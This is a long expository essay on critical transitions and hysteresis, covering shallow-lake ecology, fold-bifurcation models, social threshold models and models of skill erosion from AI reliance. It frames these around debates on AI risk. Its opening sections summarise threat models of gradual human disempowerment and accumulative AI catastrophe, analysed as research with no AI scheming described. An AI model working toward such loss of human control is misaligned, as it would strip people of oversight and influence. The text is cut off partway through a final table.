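# Critical transitions and hysteresis in gradual societal change

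## How can slow change produce an abrupt shift that is hard to undo?

A critical transition is an abrupt shift of a system from one state to another. It begins when a slowly changing outside condition, called the driver, crosses a threshold, and the system's own feedback then completes the shift. Examples of drivers are the nutrients that wash off farmland into a lake and the price and quality of the AI tools that firms can buy. Critical transitions often come with hysteresis, a dependence on history in which the driver value that triggers the shift differs from the value that reverses it. With hysteresis, returning the driver to its level just before the shift does not restore the old state.

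Most of the theory comes from ecology. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) pointed out that in some natural systems a tiny further change in conditions is enough to cause a dramatic shift, though people who see such a shift tend to look for a sudden, large cause. The same idea now appears in arguments about AI, where people disagree over how much safety slow change provides.

One view is that slow change leaves time to notice and correct errors. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its strategy statement on artificial general intelligence, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening", to adapt the economy and to write regulation. But in *AI progress and recommendations*, the company allowed that superintelligence might spread too fast for society to adapt in the "normal way", and that typical regulation might then achieve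 little.

The argument that slow change leaves time to correct course assumes that harm becomes visible roughly as it builds, and that people can still reverse it once they notice. Critics doubt both assumptions. They argue that a slow driver can push a society over a threshold while visible indicators barely move, and that undoing the shift may require a much larger change than the one that caused it.

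The best-known version of this worry is the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Wages have taken around 60% of US output for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, these systems will no longer depend on people or be under the same pressure to serve them, even if no AI system plots or seizes anything. Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice the change, because output and living standards could rise while the human share of economic decisions shrinks. Even people who noticed would face a feedback loop, because firms that gain from replacing workers can spend the gains on influencing the states and cultures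 that might restrain them. Eventually, humanity would be unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a related idea that ends instead in sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasted a "decisive" catastrophe, caused in one event by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-related disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Her illustration is set in 2040, when deepfakes have ruined public debate, automation has destroyed jobs, and trust in institutions is low. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that might once have coordinated a response no longer can. To the objection that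 nobody could track so many interacting harms, Kasirzadeh replied that the complexity is a reason to build monitoring that looks for signs of an approaching threshold. The need for such monitoring may not be a reason to expect it to work, and she lists identifying those signs among the open questions.

Neither hypothesis specifies a threshold in detail. Kulveit and colleagues leave locating any tipping points to future research. Kasirzadeh leaves threshold values outside her scope and mentions catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps under smooth change, in a footnote without applying it. The requirements for such a threshold would be easier to see in a lake, where ecologists have observed the shift in both directions and experimented on it.

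### The lake that turns turbid

Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, gathered field evidence for such shifts, which they said had seemed easier to demonstrate in models than in the real world. Shallow lakes were among their best cases. In its original condition, a shallow lake usually has clear water and dense underwater plants, which help keep the water clear. The plants take up nutrients that would otherwise feed algae, hold down the sediment, and shelter *Daphnia*, the water fleas that graze on algae, from fish. Clear water in turn lets in the light that the plants need to grow. This is feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause.

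If fertiliser and sewage raise the nutrient level year after year, the water hardly changes for a long time, because the plants offset much of the extra supply. Eventually the water becomes too turbid for the plants to survive, and most of them disappear, along with their clearing effect on the water. Fish eat the *Daphnia* that the plants had sheltered and stir up mud as they feed on the bottom. The turbid water keeps new plants from establishing, so the turbid state also maintains itself.

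Over a middle range of nutrient levels, then, the lake can remain in either of two states, depending on its history. These are called alternative stable states, and a system that has two of them at the same driver value is bistable.

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands shows the pattern. Its stoneworts (plant-like algae that grow on the lake bed) collapsed in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose. Managers then gradually cut the nutrient load, but the stoneworts came back only in the 1990s, at a much lower phosphorus level than when they had collapsed.

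Fish removal provides a second and arguably better kind of evidence. Scheffer and colleagues described whole-lake experiments in which managers temporarily removed a large part of the fish, and the lake cleared and stayed clear, provided the nutrient level was not too high. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) likewise reports that temporarily reducing fish stocks can often return a turbid lake to a clear state. A lake with only one stable state should have become turbid again once the fish recovered.

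This generalises only partly. Deeper lakes may respond smoothly to nutrients. EcoShape's *Sediment and ecology in delta lakes* also cautions that nearly all the theory rests on models of uniform, well-mixed systems, while real ecosystems are far more complex. This limitation probably matters more for societies, which are much less well mixed than lakes.

### The smallest model with a fold

One short equation reproduces the whole pattern:

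dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, a is the driver, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. Negative x represents clear water and positive x represents turbid water, though the values have no units and don't describe an actual lake. The term x is the feedback, which pushes the state further from zero. The term −x³ counteracts this feedback, and is negligible near zero but dominant far from it.

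The system is at rest when dx/dt = 0, which means a = x³ − x. This equation has three solutions when a is between −0.385 and 0.385. The outer two are stable. The middle one is unstable and separates two basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which the system settles into each stable state. The unstable solution meets a stable one where the slope of the right-hand side of the dx/dt equation, 1 − 3x², is zero. This happens at x = ±0.577, where a = ∓0.385. Each meeting point is called a fold bifurcation, or saddle-node bifurcation, and beyond it both solutions disappear.

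If the system starts on the lower branch, at a = −0.385 and x = −1.155, and a rises very slowly, x increases to −1 at a = 0, −0.787 at a = 0.3, and −0.577 at a = 0.385. If a rises any further, the lower state no longer exists. The only remaining resting state is near x = 1.155, so x jumps there, three times as far as it moved during the entire approach.

Suppose we now lower a to 0.3. The state settles at 1.125, not at the −0.787 it had at that value on the way up. Lowering a to 0 gives x = 1. The upper state disappears only when a falls to −0.385, and x then drops to −1.155. So although a small increase in a triggered the shift, reversing it requires lowering a by 0.77.

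The model's behavior before the jump matters most for the dispute. The distance from the lower state to the unstable one measures the system's resilience, meaning how large a disturbance it can recover from. This distance is 1 at a = 0, 0.45 at a = 0.3, and 0.11 at a = 0.38. So as a rises from 0 to 0.3, the state moves by only 0.21, but the system loses more than half of its resilience. Scheffer and colleagues also found that in all the models of ecosystems with alternative stable states, gradual change may leave the visible condition almost untouched and still make a collapse more likely.

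The indicator drifts before the fold and moves faster as it gets closer, with more than a third of the drift occurring in the last ninth of the driver's change. Someone who knew the equation and had clean data could anticipate the fold. Nobody has the equation for a society, so researchers have turned to statistical signs in the fluctuations around the state.

### Four responses to a slow driver

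Not every system that responds strongly to a driver has a fold. Scheffer and colleagues gave a slightly richer lake model in which a single knob takes the system from harmless to hopeless:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x), where f(x) = xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here x is the amount of nutrients suspended in algae, which make the water turbid, and a is the nutrient load from outside. The lake removes nutrients at rate b. The last term is internal recycling, where f(x) switches from near 0 to near 1 around the threshold h, the exponent p sets how sharp the switch is, and r sets how strong the recycling is. Two stable states are possible only if the steepest slope of r·f(x) exceeds b, meaning that over some range of x, recycling increases faster than removal as x rises.

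Setting b = h = 1 and p = 2 simplifies the arithmetic. Two stable states appear once r passes 1.54. Once r passes 2, the lake no longer clears at any physically possible load. The table shows results for four strengths of recycling.

| Recycling strength r | Response | Load at which the lake turns turbid | Load at which it clears again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proportional | Gradual, no threshold | Gradual, no threshold |
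| 1.5 | Steep but reversible | About 0.20 | About 0.20 |
| 1.8 | Fold with hysteresis | 0.154 | 0.094 |
| 2.2 | Permanent loss | 0.121 | −0.105, an impossible load |

Without recycling, turbidity is a/b, and each extra unit of nutrients raises it by the same amount. This constant response is an unstated premise of the argument from slowness.

At r = 1.5, there is only one stable state at each load. Raising the load from 0.190 to 0.215 more than doubles the turbidity, which an observer with annual data would probably report as a collapse, but lowering the load by the same small amount reverses the entire increase.

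At r = 1.8 the lake behaves like the cubic model, with a jump at one load and a return at a much lower one. At r = 2.2 the return point lies below zero, so the lake would stay turbid even if managers stopped all outside nutrients. Cloud forests may be a real example of the second case. Their canopy condenses water out of passing cloud, and Scheffer and colleagues noted that once people cut the trees, the ground can become too dry for the forest to grow back. Even at r = 2.2, the shift in the model may not be permanent, because clear water remains a stable state. A large enough direct shock to the lake, such as removing most of the fish, might restore it, although reducing the nutrient load would not.

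Lakes with r = 1.5 and r = 1.8 would look much the same on the way up, so abruptness alone does not prove hysteresis. Scheffer and colleagues argued that in their own field, neither a large observed shift nor a demonstrated feedback is enough to prove it, since a weak feedback only steepens the curve. Indices of the Pacific Ocean ecosystem, for example, jumped around 1977 and again around 1989, but the cause remained poorly understood. In their view, the strongest cases combine repeated shifts with studies of the feedbacks that hold each state in place and with models that fit the field data. Walker and Meyers (2004) assembled a database of ecological and social-ecological thresholds largely to separate systems with alternative stable states from systems that merely change fast, because the two need very different management.

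All of these models also assume that someone outside the system can reverse the driver, as a water authority can for a lake. In a society that adopts AI, the people who would have to reverse the adoption live inside the system and depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues warned that gradual disempowerment may subvert the usual ways of correcting course. If they are right, the disempowerment could be permanent even if the underlying curve has no fold. This argument is separate from the one about lakes, and evidence for a fold would not show whether it is correct.

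### Three ways to tip

A system can also tip without its driver crossing a fold. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) sorted tipping into three kinds and showed that each can produce a shift alone or in combination with the others.

In bifurcation-induced tipping, the case described earlier, the driver passes the point where the current state ceases to exist. The drying of the Sahara is a probable example. Until about 5,000 years ago, much of it had vegetation, lakes and wetlands. Summer sunlight in the northern hemisphere had been declining smoothly for millennia because of slow changes in the Earth's orbit, but dust in ocean sediments records an abrupt switch to desert. Scheffer and colleagues cited climate models in which feedback between plants and rainfall can turn a smooth decline in sunlight into an abrupt shift like this.

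In noise-induced tipping, a random shock pushes the system into another basin of attraction, where it stays, even if the driver hasn't changed. In the cubic model with a = 0, this takes an upward shock of more than 1, while at a = 0.3 a shock of 0.45 is enough. At Lake Apopka in Florida, a hurricane in 1947 wiped out the water plants and probably triggered the collapse of water quality. Farming around the lake, a slow driver, had been making it more vulnerable for years. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis has the same form, with the cyberattack as the shock. Scheffer and colleagues observed that people tend to focus on the hurricane. They thought it more practical to work on the slow changes, which managers can measure and modify, than to try to predict or prevent the shocks.

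In rate-induced tipping, the driver changes too fast for the system to keep up, even though it crosses no fold and there need be no shock. For example, a hiker in fog might be following a guide and able to see 15 metres ahead. The hiker walks faster as the gap grows, at one metre per second for every 10 metres of gap. If the guide walks at one metre per second, the gap settles at 10 metres and the guide stays in sight. If the guide walks at two metres per second, the hiker would match that pace only at a gap of 20 metres, but loses sight of the guide at 15. The critical pace is therefore 1.5 metres per second. The path itself has not changed, and if the guide had stopped at any point before disappearing from view, the hiker would have caught up.

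In Ashwin and colleagues' simplest model, the system moves towards a resting point at a rate M times its distance from it, while the resting point drifts at speed r. The lag settles at r/M, and the system tips if that exceeds a "tipping radius" R. They obtained the same result in a nonlinear model, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, where the driver λ rises at a constant rate r. If λ is held at any value, the system always has a stable state, with an unstable one at a fixed distance from it, so there is no fold to cross. In terms of y = x + λ, the equation becomes dy/dt = y² − μ + r, which has a resting point only if r does not exceed μ. Above that rate, y grows without limit from any starting point.

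In the dispute over AI, "slow" therefore needs a point of comparison. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, remarked that the disempowerment is gradual only by comparison with the standard scenarios of sudden takeover. A change could easily be slow by that standard and still be faster than schools can retrain people or legislatures can pass laws. Slowing the change can prevent rate-induced tipping altogether, but at a fold it only delays the shift, unless somebody uses the extra time to stop the driver before it reaches the threshold.

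## Do societies really have alternative stable states?

Ecologists could test the theory by experimenting on whole lakes, but nobody can experiment on a whole country in this way. The case for alternative stable states in societies rests on models of how people influence each other, a few small experiments, and historical records in which many things changed at once. It is fairly easy to show with models that such states are possible, but much harder to find a society that demonstrably has them.

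### One hundred people in a square

The best-known argument for expecting social thresholds is a thought experiment about riots. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Thresholds vary because some people want to riot more than others and the risk of arrest falls as the riot grows.

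Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but nobody joins the person who breaks the window. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would surely describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

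The general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the crowd comes to rest where F(r) = r. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with an average of 25 and varied its spread. With a standard deviation just under 12.2, about six people riot. Just above 12.2, nearly everyone does.

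This jump is a fold bifurcation. Below the critical spread of 12.2, the equation F(r) = r has three solutions: a small riot, a large riot and an unstable point between them. At 12.2 the small riot and the unstable point merge, and above it only the large riot remains.

In Granovetter's simplest version, no one who joins the riot leaves, so there is no return path. The same equation produces a return path if people leave when the riot becomes too small for them. The driver here is the average threshold, which more police might raise, for example. If the crowd is large and the standard deviation stays at 12.2, the low state disappears when the average falls to about 25, and almost everyone joins. Most rioters then don't leave until the average rises to about 75. At an average of 50, either almost no one or almost everyone is rioting, depending on what happened earlier.

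Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, 37% of them will contain no instigator, and another 14% will stop at one rioter, as happens when the person with threshold 1 is missing. Two similar cities could therefore have very different histories by luck. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that much of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. They let people act slightly too early or too late, with an average error rate of 3%. In crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, only a quarter of the riots without errors had reached nearly everyone, but all of those with errors did so within 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 took 10 steps, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable.

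A country is a large group, so one missing person probably matters much less than the parable suggests. The errors also started riots in crowds that had too few instigators, which is noise-induced tipping in a social model. A quiet state that is stable in theory may last only until enough people happen to act in error. Macy and Evtushenko still agree with Granovetter that a cascade can get stuck at a level that doesn't reflect what people want, an idea that the economist Timur Kuran applied to revolutions. They also note that the 1978 article contained no empirical test.

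### Overturning a name

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested a related idea on real people. They recruited 194 subjects online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players were paired at random within their group, saw a picture of a face, and simultaneously typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only the choices in their own pair and didn't know the group's size. Even so, every group quickly settled on a single name.

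The researchers then added confederates who kept pushing a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the population. The old name survived in all five, and by the last round only 6% of the ordinary players, on average, were using the new one. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players switched to the new name. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name succeeded only in the group with the extra one. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold in this game was between those two sizes.

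The result is clean, but it comes from only ten groups. It also disagrees with some earlier theory, which put the critical minority at 10%, while observers of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% or even 40%. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be universal. In their model, the figure depends on how many past encounters people take into account. With the memory length that fitted their players, about 12 encounters, it approaches 24.3% in large populations.

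The naming game shows that people, and not only simulated agents, can keep a convention against a sizeable minority and then abandon it when the minority is slightly larger. But the players didn't care about the name, whereas people do care about religion, gender roles and party loyalty, and may lose friends as well as money when they break a norm. Centola and colleagues extended their model to agents with a bias towards the established convention and found that a slightly larger minority would still be enough to overturn it, but this result comes from a calculation and not from the players' behaviour. Random pairing also makes the groups as well mixed as the lakes in the textbook models, while real acquaintances form clusters.

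The more important gap for the question of alternative stable states is that the experiment didn't test whether the change reverses when the minority shrinks. Each group faced a minority of one fixed size, so the experiment shows a threshold in only one direction. The payoffs suggest that players would keep the new name if the confederates left, because either name earns the same money as long as everyone uses it. The committed share would then be zero, as it was at the start, but the convention would be different, which would be real hysteresis. This seems fairly easy to test.

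### Unemployment that stays up

Economists also use the word hysteresis, but often for processes without a fold. In *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers (1986) tried to explain why European unemployment had kept rising since the early 1970s. British unemployment had peaked at 3.3% in the quarter-century after the Second World War, but was over 12% when they wrote.

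Their main explanation concerns who sets wages. Imagine a firm with 100 workers whose union bargains for the highest wage at which all 100 can expect to keep their jobs. Demand falls unexpectedly, and the firm lays off ten. At the next negotiation, the union represents the 90 who remain, the "insiders", and asks for the highest wage that will keep 90 people employed. If demand recovers as everyone expects, the insiders take the recovery as higher pay, and the ten outsiders stay out. In its purest form, the argument is

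n(t) = n(t − 1) + e(t)

where n is employment and e is the unexpected part of the change in demand. Nothing in this equation pulls employment back to an earlier level.

The other mechanism is that people who are unemployed for a long time lose skills and stop looking for work, and employers become wary of them. The long-term unemployed then compete less for jobs and put less downward pressure on wages, so high unemployment no longer corrects itself in the usual way.

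Shocks have lasting effects in the insider equation, but the equation doesn't have two stable states. In the cubic model of the previous section, with a = 0, an upward shock of 0.5 to the lower state fades completely, while a shock of 1.5 moves the system permanently to the other state. In the insider equation, the full effect of both shocks persists, and an equal surprise in the opposite direction cancels either one. There is no threshold, and reversing a change doesn't take a larger shock than the one that caused it. Blanchard and Summers said they were using "hysteresis" loosely, for any case where unemployment depends very heavily on its own past. Loss of skills could arguably produce a true second state if firms responded to weaker applicants by opening fewer jobs and so kept people out of work for longer, but someone would have to show that this feedback is strong enough.

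The evidence that recessions leave lasting damage has grown since. Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, studied 190 countries and found that the output lost in financial crises and some political crises was highly persistent. Blanchard, Eugenio Cerutti and Summers (2015), in *Inflation and Activity*, studied 122 recessions in 23 countries over 50 years and found that output stayed below its earlier trend after a high proportion of them. The recessions may not have caused all of these losses, because worsening growth prospects can both bring on a recession and hold output down afterwards. Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers therefore looked separately at recessions that central banks had deliberately caused to bring down inflation, and often found persistent losses there too.

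Economies clearly don't always bounce back, but the output data don't establish that they settle into a second stable state. The eventual recovery doesn't refute this either. British unemployment was below 6% by 2000, but labour law, unions and benefits had all changed by then, so the fall doesn't show whether unemployment would have come back down under the conditions of the 1970s.

### Parties that cannot make up

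In *Polarization and tipping points* (2021), Macy, Ma and colleagues built a model much closer to the lake. They wanted to know why a deadly pandemic had not united American politicians the way the Depression and the Second World War had.

The model is a legislature with two parties of 50 members. Each member has a position between −1 and +1 on ten issues, and the starting positions are random and unrelated to party. At each step, one member meets another and either moves towards that person's views or away from them. The choice depends on the distance between the two:

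D = β × (party distance) + (1 − β) × (issue distance)

Party distance is 0 within a party and 1 across parties, issue distance runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how much party matters. The probability of moving closer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(10(D − 1 + α)))

where α is intolerance of disagreement.

The same levels of intolerance and party loyalty can produce either state, depending on history. With β = 0.3, α = 0.4 and random starting positions, two members of opposite parties typically have an issue distance of about 0.18. This makes D about 0.43, and they move closer with a probability of about 85%. If the parties are already at opposite extremes on every issue, D is 1 and the probability drops to about 2%, so they tend to stay polarized.

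Macy and colleagues also started the model in a completely polarized state and lowered the control parameters. They found asymmetric loops, in which polarization collapsed only at a much lower level of intolerance or party loyalty than the one at which it took off. In some cases, no recovery was possible, according to *The Tipping Point for Legislative Polarization*, a summary from RPI, where several of them work. They modeled a common threat as an extra issue on which all members initially agree. Because members influence each other on this issue as on any other, a sufficiently divided legislature can become divided over the threat too.

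Two other models also support the idea of alternative stable states. Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, found a "fluid" regime with weak identities and mixed social contacts, and a "solid" one with strong identities and uniform groups. They suggest that greater freedom to associate with similar people causes the sharp transition to the solid regime, and that making such contact harder again doesn't readily undo it. *The evolution of polarization in the legislative branch of government* models polarization with equations instead of individual agents. When its parameter a is below 1, polarization settles at one level whatever its starting value, but when a is above 1, it goes to zero or the maximum depending on where it started.

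The agreement among these three models is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All three contain feedback in which division causes more division, and such feedback, when strong enough, often produces two states. The equation-based model has the best link to data, since its creators fitted it to the voting records of 30 US Congresses and reported that it predicted them well. But American polarization rose over most of that period, so the records provide little evidence about how it would fall. Macy and colleagues describe their model as theoretical, a way of generating hypotheses for others to test, and it covers legislators, not the public.

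### Few thresholds in the data

Some of the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with alternative stable states comes from ecology, where the idea has had the most support. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) gathered 36 meta-analyses with over 4,600 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and land clearance. If thresholds are common, pressure that is strong enough should produce a new kind of response, and the measured effects should spread out or split into two clusters.

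In 23 of the 36 meta-analyses, the response changed as the pressure increased. The spread of responses changed significantly in only eight, and only three of these fitted the pattern expected if a new response appeared above a threshold. None of the 36 had two clusters. The effects mostly grew gradually with pressure and varied a lot throughout.

Hillebrand and colleagues demonstrated a weakness in their own test. When they simulated data with known thresholds and added only moderate noise, the search for two clusters failed almost completely. Pooling data from many systems can also hide thresholds. If one pond tips at twice its normal nutrient load and another at five times, a chart of a few hundred such ponds may look smooth even if every pond changed abruptly. So the finding is consistent with many thresholds or with few. Hillebrand and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out tipping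 points, but they argue that managers cannot use a threshold that nobody can detect in advance. That seems right, though knowing that a threshold might exist could still be a reason for caution.

Ecologists who study longer records have objected. *Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets*, which synthesises a collection of studies based largely on sediments, reports that ecosystems have repeatedly reorganised under outside pressure and argues that short studies can miss this. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* calls threshold responses common but hard to predict. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy development* attributes much of the disagreement to researchers working at different scales, on different ecosystems and with different methods. An abrupt reorganisation in a sediment core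 still does not prove that there are two stable states, for the reasons that applied to the Pacific jumps in the previous section.

The evidence for alternative stable states is now disputed even for shallow lakes. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns in shallow lake chlorophyll-a*, Thomas Davidson, Carl Sayer and colleagues (2023) examined data from about 900 lakes in Denmark and the United States. If the classic account held generally, lakes with similar nutrient levels should fall into a clear group and a turbid group. The researchers found no such pattern in chlorophyll, the usual measure of algae. The fish-removal experiments remain evidence about the individual lakes they tested directly, but the new result suggests that lakes with two stable states are less typical than textbooks imply. This weakens the case for alternative stable states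 in societies, because social scientists drew much of their confidence in the idea from lakes.

Manjana Milkoreit (2023) argues in *Social tipping points everywhere?* that researchers looking for quick solutions to climate change have called many hoped-for changes "social tipping points" without first showing that they have the properties of one. Solar panels or vegetarian diets, for example, may spread rapidly without passing a tipping point. The label matters because it implies that a small push will be enough and that the result will last.

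It often isn't obvious what the two states are. Global Tipping Points (2023), a scientific assessment of the subject, gives the example of a fishing community. The tipping point might be when the fish stock collapses, when most families start earning their living some other way, or when people stop thinking of themselves as a fishing village. Surveys could detect the change in livelihoods, but detecting the change in identity would require interviews, and regular data on either probably don't exist. If researchers choose the state after seeing the outcome, they can find a tipping point in almost any history.

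Even if the sceptics are right, a society could lose a great deal through small changes that add up, without passing a fold bifurcation. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warned that waiting for clear tipping points means overlooking such changes, while people gradually forget what a healthy ecosystem looked like.

### One jump or a thousand small ones

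Societies are also more spread out and uneven than the simple models assume. Max Rietkerk and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evasion of tipping in complex systems through spatial pattern formation* that this can prevent a single large collapse even in ecosystems. In a model that treats dry grassland as uniform, all the vegetation dies when rainfall drops to a certain level. If the model includes space, the plants can regroup into patches, survive with less rain than that, and disappear patch by patch. The equivalent in a society would be regions, firms or professions changing one at a time.

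In the cubic model, a smooth national trend can hide abrupt local changes that are hard to reverse. Suppose 1,000 towns each follow dx/dt = (a + h) + x − x³ and don't influence each other, where a is the national driver and h is a local offset spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. As a rises slowly, the first town jumps at a = −0.115 and the last at 0.885, and the national average climbs with no visible break. As a falls again, the towns return one by one between 0.115 and −0.885. At a = 0, about 115 towns are in the upper state when a is rising, compared with about 885 when it is falling.

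So differences between towns can smooth out the overall jump without removing the hysteresis. A gradual trend is therefore not evidence that a change will be easy to reverse, and it may not reveal a threshold even if one exists. If towns influence each other strongly enough, their separate jumps merge back into one.

### Running the driver backwards

As in the lake model, an abrupt rise can't show whether a society has two stable states. Nor can signs that a state is weakening. Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Early warning of critical transitions* that a state can lose its stability and be replaced by another that grows smoothly out of it, and that the standard indicators don't distinguish this from an approaching jump.

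The direct test for alternative stable states is to raise the driver, lower it again, and compare the system at the same driver value on the way up and on the way down. In the cubic model, the two paths differ between the folds no matter how slowly the driver moves. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses this model.

Most historical evidence fails the condition "no matter how slowly". Suppose people's habits simply follow prices with a delay of five years. If a price index rises by two points a year for a few decades and then falls at the same rate, habits will trail it by ten points in each direction. A chart of habits against prices would show a loop 20 points wide, though there is only one stable state. Halving the speed of the price change would halve the loop's width, whereas a loop caused by a fold would keep some width however slow the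 change. Telling the two apart requires reversals at different speeds, or a long wait after the driver stops changing, while other conditions stay constant. The British labour market from 1970 to 2000 does not meet that last requirement, and probably almost no national history spanning several decades does.

A more practical test is to push the system directly without changing the driver, as lake managers did when they removed the fish. A government could support a new practice in some randomly chosen towns for two years and then stop. If those towns kept the practice for many years while the others never took it up, under the same prices and laws, this would be good evidence of two stable states. The test should also vary the size of the push, because if there is a true second state, only a large push has a lasting effect, whereas in the insider model of unemployment a push of any size does.

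## Could reliance on AI become hard to reverse because skills and knowledge are lost?

In several models from 2026, reliance on AI reinforces itself through a feedback much like the one between water plants and clear water. People who rely on AI practise less, so their unaided skill declines and working without AI becomes even less worthwhile. The models' assumptions determine whether this feedback produces two stable states, and how far conditions would have to change before people went back to unaided work. These assumptions are easy to miss in the equations, and the most important is probably how fast people regain a lost skill.

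### Twenty holdouts among ten thousand

The simplest of these models comes from Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. A large population performs one task. A person working without AI earns their skill s, which lies between 0 and 1. A person working with AI earns a benefit b, whatever their skill, so b = 0.6 means that AI-assisted work is worth 60% of a full expert's work. This b is the driver, and it rises as AI gets better or cheaper. Skill changes at the rate

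ds/dt = λ(1 − s) without AI, and ds/dt = −λs with AI

so practice pulls it towards 1 and reliance lets it decay towards 0. From time to time, each person looks at someone chosen at random and, if that person works the other way, copies them with probability

P = ½ + (β/2) × (the other person's earnings − one's own)

where β, set to 0.8, is how much pay matters. An expert who meets an AI user earning 0.6 therefore switches with a probability of 34%, even though it means a pay cut. People also judge by what the other person earns today. An AI user who copies a skilled non-user goes on to earn their own eroded skill, which may be close to nothing.

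If x is the share of people using AI, and m is the average skill of those who don't, adoption follows

dx/dt = λ_R · β · x(1 − x)(b − m)

where λ_R is how often people reconsider. In a population of experts, m is 1, so AI spreads only when b exceeds 1, meaning that AI-assisted work must pay better than expert work.

To see how reliance might reverse, suppose everyone uses AI and has lost their skill, and one person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, stops using it. He roughly assumes that people compare themselves with someone else and reconsider about once a week, and that skills take about five weeks to adapt. Everyone the holdout meets uses AI, so if pay hardly mattered, about half of these comparisons would end with the holdout returning to AI. The average attempt would then last two weeks, while relearning the skill takes five. Dividing the first time by the second gives the timescale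 ratio, ρ = 2/5 = 0.4.

Holdouts start with no skill, and their skill rises to 1 − e^(−λt) after time t. While a holdout's skill is below b, the holdout is more likely to copy an AI user than an AI user is to copy the holdout. Above b, the AI user is more likely to do the copying. Lambiotte showed that holdouts multiply only if their skill, averaged over the whole attempt, exceeds b. When pay hardly matters, this average is ρ/(1 + ρ), or 0.29. With β = 0.8, the least skilled holdouts give up first, which raises the average to 0.32. A population relying on AI therefore returns to unaided work only if b falls below about 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, reliance on AI and unaided work are both stable. In simulations that started with 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, the holdouts' chance of bringing the others back to unaided work fell to zero between b = 0.30 and b = 0.34.

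The speed at which people lose their skills doesn't affect either threshold. At the adoption threshold everyone is still an expert, and at the return threshold everyone has already lost their skill, so it doesn't matter how quickly they lost it. The speed of relearning does matter, because a holdout who tries to return has to relearn the skill. Doubling that speed raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. If skills didn't erode at all, both thresholds would be at 1 and there would be no gap between them.

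How fast skills erode matters for populations between the two extremes. At b = 0.6, the unstable state separating the two basins of attraction is at 71% adoption if skills erode half as fast as people relearn them, 59% if the speeds are equal, and 48% if skills erode twice as fast. Real professions are surely still between the extremes, since most of their members trained without AI.

At b = 0.6, a population that relies on AI earns 0.6 per person when it could earn 1, but whether it stays in that state depends heavily on impatience. If time is measured in weeks, someone who kept working without AI would earn more than 0.6 after less than five weeks, make up the lost income after about eleven, and be better off from then on. Nobody in the model does this calculation, and no employer pays for the eleven weeks. Lambiotte lists forward-looking decisions as a future extension, and they might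 well shrink the range in which both states are stable. The model's numbers don't come from data, and its exact thresholds change under a less erratic rule in which people copy only those who earn more, though both states remain stable under that rule.

### Seventy years or two

A loop in historical data is weak evidence of two stable states, because slow adjustment also produces a loop (see the previous section). Lambiotte's model can distinguish the two causes. He gave people a 2% chance of switching at random each time they reconsidered, so that there was always someone to copy. This narrows the range with two stable states to values of b between 0.48 and 0.82, with a proper fold now at each end. He then raised b steadily from 0.1 to 1.2, held it, and lowered it again. The times in the table use the weekly clock.

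| Time for b to rise from 0.1 to 1.2 | Adoption crosses one half going up | Adoption crosses one half coming down | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely slow (the folds) | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| About 70 years | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| About 2 years | 1.11 | 0.19 | 0.92 |

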